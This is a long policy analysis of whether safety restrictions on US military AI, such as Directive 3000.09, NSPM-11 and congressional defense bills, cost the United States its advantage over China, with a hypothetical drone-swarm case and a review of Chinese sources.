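# Military AI in the US–China competition: do safety restrictions cost the United States its advantage?

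## The restrictions on military AI and the two arguments about them

Military artificial intelligence (AI) includes software that helps staff find targets, weapons that select their own targets, and general-purpose language models, the same kind civilians use, applied to intelligence and planning. The United States and China are both building such systems, each with the other in mind. American forces work under restrictions, which here means any rule, review, test, contract term or treaty that limits how they build, buy or use military AI. Officials and scholars disagree about whether those restrictions are making the country lose its advantage.

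People who make the speed argument hold that restrictions slow American military AI enough to help China, and that this harm outweighs the benefit. They argue that a weapon deters nobody until it is approved, and that Chinese developers are not waiting for approval.

The norm-setting argument is that a state gains by adopting limits on military AI and spreading them, even while it competes with a rival. Its proponents say that tested weapons fail less often, that soldiers and allies trust them more, and that the rival may eventually accept limits of its own.

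Both arguments have supporters involved in the policy. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" while competitors kept deploying autonomous systems. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported that in October 2026 a spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force, speaking about buying equipment, promised that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the department's policy on autonomous weapons under President Biden, takes the other side. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he argued that reviewing such weapons makes troops more confident in them and gives other countries a model to copy.

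The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Trump's memorandum also requires rigorous testing, and Horowitz wants more autonomy in American weapons. They disagree about how much capability or time the armed forces lose for each increase in safety.

### Who can lift which restriction

The broadest restriction is the law of war, the treaties and customary rules that require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. A government may withdraw from a treaty, but no American official can waive the law of war, even when following it causes delay.

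Pentagon policy is easier to change. The secretary of defense can have its main text on this subject, Directive 3000.09, rewritten, and the deputy secretary can waive parts of it. Congress cannot veto either step, but it must be notified of both. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and report annually, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* added the same deadline for reporting waivers, along with the rationale and expected duration of each and a description of the weapon. The policy applies only to the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

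Testing and evaluation means checking that a system works as intended under realistic conditions. Directive 3000.09 requires it for every weapon the directive covers, without a waiver. The Pentagon could still rewrite the requirement or underfund the testing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a budget request that would cut the Pentagon's operational test office by two-thirds. In June 2026, the Senate panel approved a draft that would write the review process and testing criteria into law, after which only Congress could remove them.

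A vendor's usage policy is an AI company's rules on what customers may do with its models. The company can relax these rules, and the Pentagon can bargain over them or buy elsewhere. In 2026 the Pentagon adopted a contract standard of "any lawful use", under which the law rather than the vendor sets the limits. Trump's memorandum also reduces vendors' control. Under it, agencies must ensure, by contract clause or otherwise, that no company can switch off an AI system on which troops depend.

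International commitments are the least binding restrictions. Fifty-eight states had endorsed the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by November 2024, but it is a political pledge that a president can drop. Countries are discussing firmer commitments under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus.

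### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012, when no other country had such a policy, and revised it in January 2023. The White House ordered another update in June 2026, and the participants in that debate quote the 2023 wording.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon chooses the target. An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if a person can watch it and stop it in time, but is then called "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon may track a target, steer itself and time its own shot, but it engages only the targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks,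 but not a model of tank.

Whether a weapon is autonomous does not depend on whether it uses artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone, circles for up to nine hours until it detects a radar signal that matches its library, then dives on the source. Gregory Allen used it to show that traditional software is enough to make a weapon autonomous. His 2022 commentary, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, was written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A drone that relies heavily on machine learning but strikes only what its operator picked is semi-autonomous.

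The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can blur in use. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive leaves open whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one and still count as a semi-autonomous weapon.

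The directive requires every covered weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls it "a flexible term" and says that what is appropriate differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that finds its own target after launch and cannot be called back. In his view, the commander who authorizes force and the operator who fires the missile have exercised the required judgment.

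The weapon must also pass tests against an enemy who adapts. It must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for further input. If engineers change the software after the first operational tests, they must test the weapon again. The Pentagon's definition of failure in the directive already includes a trade-off between safety and use. The risk of unintended attacks must be acceptable, which does not mean the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

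Some autonomous weapons then need senior review, in which top officials must approve the weapon at two points. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development, which begins after prototyping. For the second approval, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, the weapon's controls, the test plans and later the results, the risk to anyone who is not a target, and a legal review. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, operating environment or target set change substantially.

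Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack, and that select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by selecting only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

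The deputy secretary of defense may waive senior review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any of the four officials who take part in the review. The waiver does not cover the testing requirements or the military services' separate duty to review each weapon's legality.

### The ban that does not exist

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, though many people, including some in the military, believe it does. The phrase does not appear in the directive. Horowitz told reporters on the day of the 2023 revision that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. It also does not regulate research, prototyping or experiments. The Navy's Phalanx gun,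 in service since 1980, has an automatic mode that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react, and it needs no senior review because it is a defensive weapon. The United States did make an "in the loop" commitment for nuclear weapons, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

The mistake has persisted. Allen quoted an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who said in 2021 that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop", although the directive expressly exempted defensive weapons of this kind from senior review. In June 2026, an unnamed Pentagon official made the same claim about the directive in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

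This matters for the speed argument because a mistaken belief about the rules can delay a programme. Horowitz thinks the myths create "imaginary — and then real — barriers", and he proposes explaining the policy better. A supporter of the speed argument can fairly reply that a directive which senior officers still misread after a decade slows programmes, whatever its text says. That reply supports clearer wording but gives no reason to drop the tests.

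### Six effects on one drone swarm

A hypothetical programme, with invented numbers, shows how a restriction can reduce or increase military advantage. Suppose the Army wants a swarm of a hundred small attack drones to hunt mobile missile launchers where the enemy jams every radio link. Without radio links, no operator can choose the targets, so the swarm is an autonomous weapon system. Because it is used to attack, the exemptions for defensive weapons do not apply, and it needs senior review twice.

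The drawback officials mention most is delay before fielding. A nine-month delay for reviews and tests, for example, would hurt the Army if a war started in those months, or if China fielded a swarm first and stayed ahead. It would hurt much less if China spent a similar time on its own tests. The length of the delay also depends on management, since tests run while engineers are still building add fewer months than tests left to the end.

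A restriction can also lower performance. The swarm must stay within the area its commander set, and it must break off its attack when it cannot ask for new instructions. A drone that spots a launcher two kilometres outside that area may not attack it. If the swarm destroys thirty-four launchers instead of forty because of these limits, the Army will face a similar loss on every mission, even after the nine months have passed.

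Other restrictions forbid particular uses. Suppose officials approved the swarm for use against launchers, and a commander under attack wants to turn it on infantry. Because infantry are a different target set, that use needs a new review or a waiver. Or suppose the company that supplied the image-recognition model bars its use in weapons that fire without a person's approval. The Army then has to find another model.

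But testing also prevents failures. Suppose the software mistakes fuel trucks for launchers in snow. All hundred drones carry the same software, so they would all make the same mistake at once. Testing on a range would reveal the error, and retraining would take a few weeks. If the error first appeared in a war, the swarm and the element of surprise would be lost, and the people in the trucks would be killed.

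A weapon will be used only if people trust it. A brigade commander who has seen the results of tests in snow will launch it, but one who has seen only the manufacturer's brochure may leave it in storage. If it stays there for a year, the Army gains nothing from receiving it nine months early. An ally may also want to see the test results before it lets the Army launch the weapon from its territory.

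Chinese restraint is the most valuable of the possible gains and the least certain. China might confine its own swarms to attacking military equipment, or test them longer, because the United States does. This would require Chinese leaders to see the American limit, believe it, and prefer matching it to exploiting it, and American tests cannot establish any of these conditions.

The swarm also shows why there is no single figure for how much time safety takes. Suppose the first month of testing cuts the share of trucks that the software mistakes for launchers from 10 percent to 4 percent, and six more months cut it to 3 percent. Each percentage point of improvement takes about five days in the first month, but the next point takes six months. So an official who calls the last six months a waste and a critic who calls the first month indispensable can both be right.

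### Weapons, targeting software and general-purpose models

The Pentagon wrote its senior review requirement for weapons that select targets, such as the swarm. Two other kinds of military AI face different restrictions, which change the balance of the six effects.

Targeting software gathers sensor data, proposes targets and sometimes matches them to weapons, while a person decides whether to strike. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is the best-known American example. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so targeting software usually does not require senior review. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select and engage targets, because they expect targeting software to do this soon without an operator. They also argue against delay, writing that "indefinite caution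 is not a neutral posture". A narrower proposal in a House draft of the annual defense bill would require guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

Restrictions on such software mainly slow operations, because each human check delays the next strike. Delay before fielding is a smaller worry, since developers can release an early version and improve it in use. The failures also differ, since even a perfectly tested missile will hit the wrong building if the target records are wrong. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that their records, reportedly out of date, listed as a military facility.

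The military gets general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT from the civilian market. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. For general-purpose models, delay means that classified networks have older models than the public does, and Trump's memorandum gave agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures to close that gap. Forbidden uses matter more for these models than for the other systems because the seller may have a usage policy. Claude's possible role in fully autonomous weapons was one subject of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. General-purpose models are also harder to test. Testers can check a missile against its mission, but the same model may be used both to draft supply orders and to rank targets.

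Companies now also offer AI agents, models that plan and carry out a series of actions on their own. Just Security finds that these agents do not fit clearly into the Pentagon's categories. If the Army gave such an agent command of its hundred drones, the reviewers would first have to decide whether the weapon was the swarm, the agent or the two together.

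## What US policy documents say about speed and safety, 2012 to 2026

American officials have published rules and strategies for military AI since 2012, and most of these texts include a claim about how safety affects speed. The claims are good evidence of what the government believed, or wanted its staff and its rivals to think it believed. Few of them are evidence about the trade-off itself, because officials rarely measured it, for example by counting the months that a review added to a programme or the failures that it caught.

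### Safety as a condition of speed, 2012 to 2024

The first version of Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, was mostly about failure. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time that the Pentagon's guidelines were meant "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks. The directive lists possible causes, including human error, faulty code and enemy cyberattacks. It gives no failure rates, and few weapons existed then from which anyone could have calculated them.

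In February 2020, Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles, under which the Pentagon's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The most concrete is "governable", which means that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Esper called for faster adoption at the same time and did not present speed and ethics as conflicting. The Pentagon's policy on responsible AI still rested partly on these principles from Trump's first term when he blamed "previous administrations" for bureaucracy in 2026.

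The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, tried to combine the argument for speed with the argument for setting norms. Its final report of March 2021 warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade and called for the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025. The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they did not expect Russia or China to comply with one. They also devoted a chapter to "justified confidence" in AI systems, arguing that if systems behave unpredictably, commanders will not field them and operators will not use them. They based this argument on how people behave, without comparing tested and untested systems.

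Pentagon official Michael Horowitz called the 2023 revision of the department's directive on autonomous weapons "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). In the Department of Defense's announcement, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks said the revision would help the United States remain the global leader in deploying such systems and in making them safe.

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), of October 2024, made the fullest official case that rules speed up AI adoption. Biden warned that the country could lose ground to strategic competitors if it adopted AI too slowly. An accompanying framework banned some uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required agencies to assess risks and run tests before "high-impact" uses of AI. In a speech that day, national security adviser Jake Sullivan argued that agencies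 are slow to try a tool when they cannot tell whether it is reliable. He compared rules for AI to the safety standards on early railways, which let trains run faster.

The mechanism Sullivan describes is plausible, but his analogy with trains is not data. The Army colonel who misread Directive 3000.09 in 2021 is a real example of uncertainty making an official cautious. His case also complicates Sullivan's argument, because the directive had been in writing for nine years, and rules speed things up only if the people who work under them understand them.

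Sullivan's claim could in principle be tested by comparing how quickly offices adopted AI before and after they received clear rules. NSM-25 never got a fair test of this kind, because it was in force for about nineteen months, more than sixteen of them under the president who rescinded it. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the memorandum "burdened American AI adoption", but the order that replaced it contains no estimate of the burden.

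### The strategy memo of January 2026

The plainest official statement of the speed argument is a memo of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon since September 2025. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, used it to order the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to set up seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A third, GenAI.mil, gives three million staff access to commercial models. All seven projects had six months to give users a first demonstration.

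Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for the degree to which a system pursues what its developers or users want. Hegseth did not define the word, and elsewhere in the memo he used "aligned" to mean that one policy agrees with another. The technical meaning fits this sentence better, because the passage is about AI risk and the next paragraph is about frontier models, but he could have meant either.

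On either meaning, Hegseth ranks two risks without estimating either. His ranking also has little bearing on the decisions that programme managers face. Every system ever fielded was imperfect, so managers are choosing how long to test, not between speed and perfection. The manager of the imaginary drone swarm, for example, has to decide whether to spend another month on tests. That manager could accept Hegseth's ranking completely and still spend the first month on testing, which removed most of the errors, but skip the last few months.

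Hegseth's strategy memo contains no evidence that officials are habitually too cautious. If they are, his defenders can fairly argue that the memo doesn't need estimates. Its purpose is to guide a large bureaucracy's decisions when officials are in doubt, and a blunt sentence without numbers may improve those decisions.

The memo also does not mention China. Hegseth referred to "adversaries", "the enemy" and an "AI arms race", but he did not compare any American system or schedule with a foreign one. His only claim about the two sides' relative standing was that the United States already leads in putting AI to military use, a lead he dated to Trump's first term. If he is right, the country kept its lead through the years of the ethical principles, the 2023 directive and NSM-25. The restrictions might still have made the lead smaller than it would otherwise have been, but a supporter of the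 speed argument would need to show that they did.

The causes of delay are also mixed together. Hegseth told the department to eliminate "blockers" to:

- data sharing
- authorizations to operate, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network
- test and evaluation, and certification
- contracting
- hiring and talent management
- other policies that slow experiments and fielding

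Testing is one item on this list, and most of the others have little to do with whether a weapon hits the right target. If a programme waits eight months for a contract and one month for a test, dropping the test would barely shorten the delay. The memo does not break down the delay by item, so even proof that "bureaucracy" slows American military AI would not prove that safety restrictions do.

Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which coordinates AI across the department, to report every month on how quickly the projects deploy software and complete their cycles of improvement. The office must also measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions, and whether a system keeps its funding will depend largely on those figures. Hegseth did not ask for a count of errors, accidents or near misses, so the Pentagon will have no such figures to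 compare with its speed.

### What the Barrier Removal Board may waive

The memo also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. It can waive "non-statutory requirements", which are set by department policy and not by an act of Congress. In a speech three days later, Hegseth called the board a "SWAT team" and said that the department now treats barriers, including testing, as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Michael as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

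The board cannot waive a statute. One statute forbids full production of a major weapon programme before operational tests are complete, so the board cannot exempt a new bomber from that requirement. A cheap drone usually costs too little to count as a major programme, and most of the rules that apply to it are Pentagon policy, which the board can waive.

Directive 3000.09 is also Pentagon policy, so the memo, read literally, would let the board waive the directive's requirements for senior review and testing. Under the directive, only the deputy secretary may waive senior review, and nobody may waive testing. Hegseth did not mention the directive and may not have had it in mind. A cautious lawyer would say that a general power to remove barriers does not override a specific rule about who may waive what. But a programme manager in a hurry could cite the memo, which the secretary signed and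 which is more recent than the directive.

Michael's two jobs are also in tension. His office is one of the three that must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and it also runs the board that removes obstacles to AI.

Congress might not hear about such waivers. Its fiscal 2026 rule, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, covers waivers "issued under" the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon could argue that the board issues its waivers under the January memo instead.

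### Thirty days, and any lawful use

Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors to get new models to the troops within 30 days of public release, and he made this "a primary procurement criterion". There is a decent argument for such a deadline. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so by the end of a six-month evaluation the vendor would already have replaced the model being tested. Newer models may also be more reliable, in which case delay leaves soldiers with less reliable ones.

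But the memo sets the same one-month deadline for every use. That is plenty for a model that drafts supply orders, but for one that ranks targets inside Agent Network, the month has to cover installation on a classified network, security approval and any testing for mistakes the old version didn't make. The memo doesn't provide for either of two ways to allow more time: starting this work earlier, if vendors share models before release, or keeping the old model in sensitive roles while testing continues.

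The "any lawful use" order appears under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, treats the memo as one of three coordinated directives that set a "wartime-speed" agenda. The Pentagon's attempt to apply the standard to Anthropic became a public dispute within weeks.

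The standard determines who sets the limits, but not how well a model must perform. The law of war forbids indiscriminate weapons and requires precautions, but it sets no maximum error rate for a language model that reads drone footage. A vendor's rule against using its model in fully autonomous weapons can serve as a crude safety margin, whatever its motive, because it keeps the model out of the role in which an error would do the most harm. Once the Pentagon removes that rule, it must rely on its own testing, which the memo removing the rule also lists among the blockers.

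### NSPM-11: assurance alongside acceleration

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon and is a more careful document than Hegseth's. Under "adoption", one of its four pillars, agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models "without delay". Under "adaptation", they are to buy commercial or open-source technology from several suppliers and fit it to its purpose. "Accountability" forbids unlawful surveillance and ideological bias, and keeps commanders responsible for compliance.

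The remaining pillar, "assurance", is in tension with the January memo. Agencies must ensure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and they must test it rigorously. The White House defines steerability as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system to pursue" given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. In January the defense secretary told his staff to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, and in June the president told them to ensure steerability. The two orders are compatible if "imperfect" means slightly imperfect, but neither gives a threshold.

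NSPM-11 does more than mention testing. It set these deadlines:

- By 3 September, the Pentagon was to update Directive 3000.09. Other offices were to write a new governance policy for AI in national security systems and a plan for computing facilities that includes an AI test range, if Congress pays for one.
- By 3 October, the Pentagon, through the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI. A joint strategy for managing AI risk was due the same day.
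- Also by 3 October, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were to revise their buying procedures so that new models arrive quickly.

The order of these steps favours speed. The faster buying procedures and the test methods were due on the same day, but the test methods still had to go through White House review before publication. NSPM-11 also rescinded NSM-25 and its guidance immediately, while allowing 90 days for the replacement policy. Agencies kept their own internal rules in the meantime, but for at least one summer they had no government-wide framework of the kind that Sullivan said would help them move faster.

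The clause against vendors disabling AI systems also bars them from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This is meant to prevent unapproved software changes during a battle, but it also slows a vendor that finds a dangerous fault and wants to fix it quickly. The memorandum does not discuss this safety drawback. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, even where the company is only a subcontractor. They may grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), another law firm's alert, predicts that the pillars will become contract requirements.

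NSPM-11 offers little evidence for the speed argument. Trump complained about earlier bureaucracy but named no delayed programme. He also asserted that competitors use their systems "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but, like Hegseth, he did not name China or cite anything. A classified annex may contain examples. The public text orders the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including its military uses and how other governments regulate it, which is an admission that the government does not know enough about these subjects.

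Readers have disagreed about which half of the memorandum to believe. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The privacy organisation EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the language on constitutional rights "lip service". The text alone cannot refute that charge, because the answer depends on whether agencies carry out the duties it gives them by the deadlines it sets. The budget request that would cut the Pentagon's operational testing office gives critics a reason to doubt that they will.

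### The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon had until 3 September to update the directive. Just Security still described the revision as pending on 24 July, and no new text was publicly known by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without releasing it. Withholding it would depart from past practice, because the Pentagon published both the 2012 version and the 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). If a new version exists, the defense committees should know about it, since the Pentagon must notify them of any change.

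Nobody outside the government yet knows what the revision of the directive changes. Trump's instructions are less specific than some reactions to them suggest. He asked that the update ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and that it be consistent with the four pillars, which include testing. He did not ask for an end to senior review. He also ordered a yearly review, which is more frequent than before. CSIS describes it as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although the Pentagon said in 2023 that its general rules on reissuing directives were one reason for that year's update.

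Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. In his letter, Gallego (2026) described a rapid revision as a risk to American troops and allies. He asked what the Pentagon would do to offset the danger if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the human judgment of commanders and operators. An unreliable weapon can kill the people who launch it, so Gallego was not asking the Pentagon to weigh American lives against foreign ones.

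Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology will be out of date within six months, and that policymakers have to consider what adversaries are doing. Horowitz, who wrote the version of the directive now under revision, expects the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons whatever the rules require, because they have to use them. If he is right, the services would keep testing even if a safety rule were removed, so removing it would do less harm than critics fear and save less time than supporters hope.

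The revision could even make the policy stricter. Many people mistakenly believe that the directive requires a human in the loop. If the drafters shared that belief and wrote the requirement into the new text, they would ban systems that operate without one.

A public record of how the reviews have gone would help most, but hardly any of one exists. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the process. Officials who say the directive causes delay could publish the dates of each review, and those who say it prevents failures could publish the reviewers' findings. Some of this information may be secret for good reasons, but until officials release some of it, public debate about the directive will be limited to its wording.

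### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Congress took a somewhat different line from the White House. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill on 10 June, five days after NSPM-11. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee's Republican majority also accepted into the draft rules based mainly on a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

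The draft repeats the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment and adds requirements meant to define it. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack. The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms that permit manual control, send its controllers enough data to monitor it, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft also forbids using AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon. It does not forbid using AI to help choose nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in her own bill.

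These rules could set back the imaginary drone swarm far more than a nine-month delay would. Nobody can supervise or manually control a drone while the enemy is jamming its radio links, so under a strict reading the Pentagon could not use the swarm where it was built to operate. Under a looser reading, a drone would break off by itself when it lost contact or ran past its time limit. That would let the Pentagon use the swarm and keep most of the protection. The committee's enthusiasm for autonomous weapons suggests that it meant the looser reading, but the difference is large enough that a supporter of the speed argument has good reason to want that reading written down.

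The draft would also create a repository for data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Hegseth's memo already orders monthly figures on deployment speed. No official text since 2012 has been able to show whether the programmes that moved fastest also failed most often. The Pentagon could check this by comparing the two sets of data, which would help to settle the wider argument over speed and safety.

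Supporters of restriction also criticised the draft. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the Senate's efforts but found important gaps in the protection of civilians. Senator Mark Kelly, who sponsored a provision in the bill, wanted the law to guarantee that people keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Horowitz was relaxed about the directive but also favoured legislation on this point. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust safeguards in the final bill.

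The House focused more on targeting software, and its draft included a requirement for guidelines on AI that influences decisions to use force. It passed its version of the bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on that version and the Senate committee's draft. The bill was not yet law at that point.

The committee's announcement does not list which AI provisions survived. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections in its procurement and research titles on regional test hubs, test corridors for small drones, an alternative testing pathway for certain programmes, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. The headings suggest that the first two would give developers more places to test, which could reduce delays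 without removing any tests. No heading in those two titles mentions human judgment over the use of force or a repository of incidents. Those provisions may still appear elsewhere in the bill, since the previous year's rule on reporting waivers was in section 1061, much later in that act.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. It is meant to address a buying system that cannot keep pace with technological change, according to Oliverio (2026), *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. Its organisers want to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes and give the commander some of the powers of a separate service. The buying problem has little to do with safety. If the main problem is that several services buy drones separately and slowly, the United States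 could move much faster without dropping any tests.

A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon is to choose a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones.

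Setting up a command of this kind requires an act of Congress. The Senate committee had already recommended a robotics and autonomous systems command in its June draft, so the two branches broadly agree on the idea. If Congress does not pass the legislation, the organisers wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

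## What Chinese documents and contracts show about China's own restrictions

The speed argument assumes that Chinese developers spend less time on tests and approvals than American ones. Trump's June memorandum made a similar claim about competitors without giving evidence. There is some evidence on this question in articles by Chinese military researchers, the Pentagon's reports to Congress, and purchasing notices from China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

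Nobody outside China can compare the two countries' rules directly, because the PLA is not known to have published anything like Directive 3000.09. It may have no such policy, or it may keep one secret. At the UN, China's diplomats have called for some limits on autonomous weapons, but their speeches do not show which approvals a Chinese programme manager needs.

### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese planners divide military modernization into three overlapping stages, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024). "Mechanization" gives the forces modern machinery, and "informatization" connects it through networks and sensors. In the last stage, "intelligentization", the PLA adds AI to its weapons, intelligence work and command. "Intelligentized warfare" is war between forces that have reached this stage. President Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentization in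 2017, and a senior general, Liu Guozhi, called it a rare chance to overtake competitors.

The Pentagon's latest annual report on China's military, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), describes how the PLA hopes to fight. Under the PLA's core concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", commanders would pool data from every service, use AI to find weak points in the American force, such as a communications hub, and strike them with whatever weapon is best placed. The Pentagon believes China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Chinese officers therefore have at least as much reason to hurry as American ones.

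According to the same report, the PLA often moves slowly. In 2024 it was still working out its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare. It had issued its previous generation of doctrine in 1999 and began replacing it only in November 2020, and its leaders have complained that they cannot update doctrine as they learn. These delays affect the competition in the same way as safety rules would, though they have other causes. If China delays fielding a drone swarm for a year because the doctrine isn't ready, the United States can spend that year on tests without falling behind.

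### Doubts in Chinese journals

Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), read 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on military AI and recorded the concerns in the 59 that discussed obstacles. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry staff wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. People who had other affiliations or gave none wrote the rest.

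The authors expected a great deal from AI, and most of them thought the United States was ahead, while Americans worry about falling behind China. A group at Tsinghua University described China's military AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers an exaggeration.

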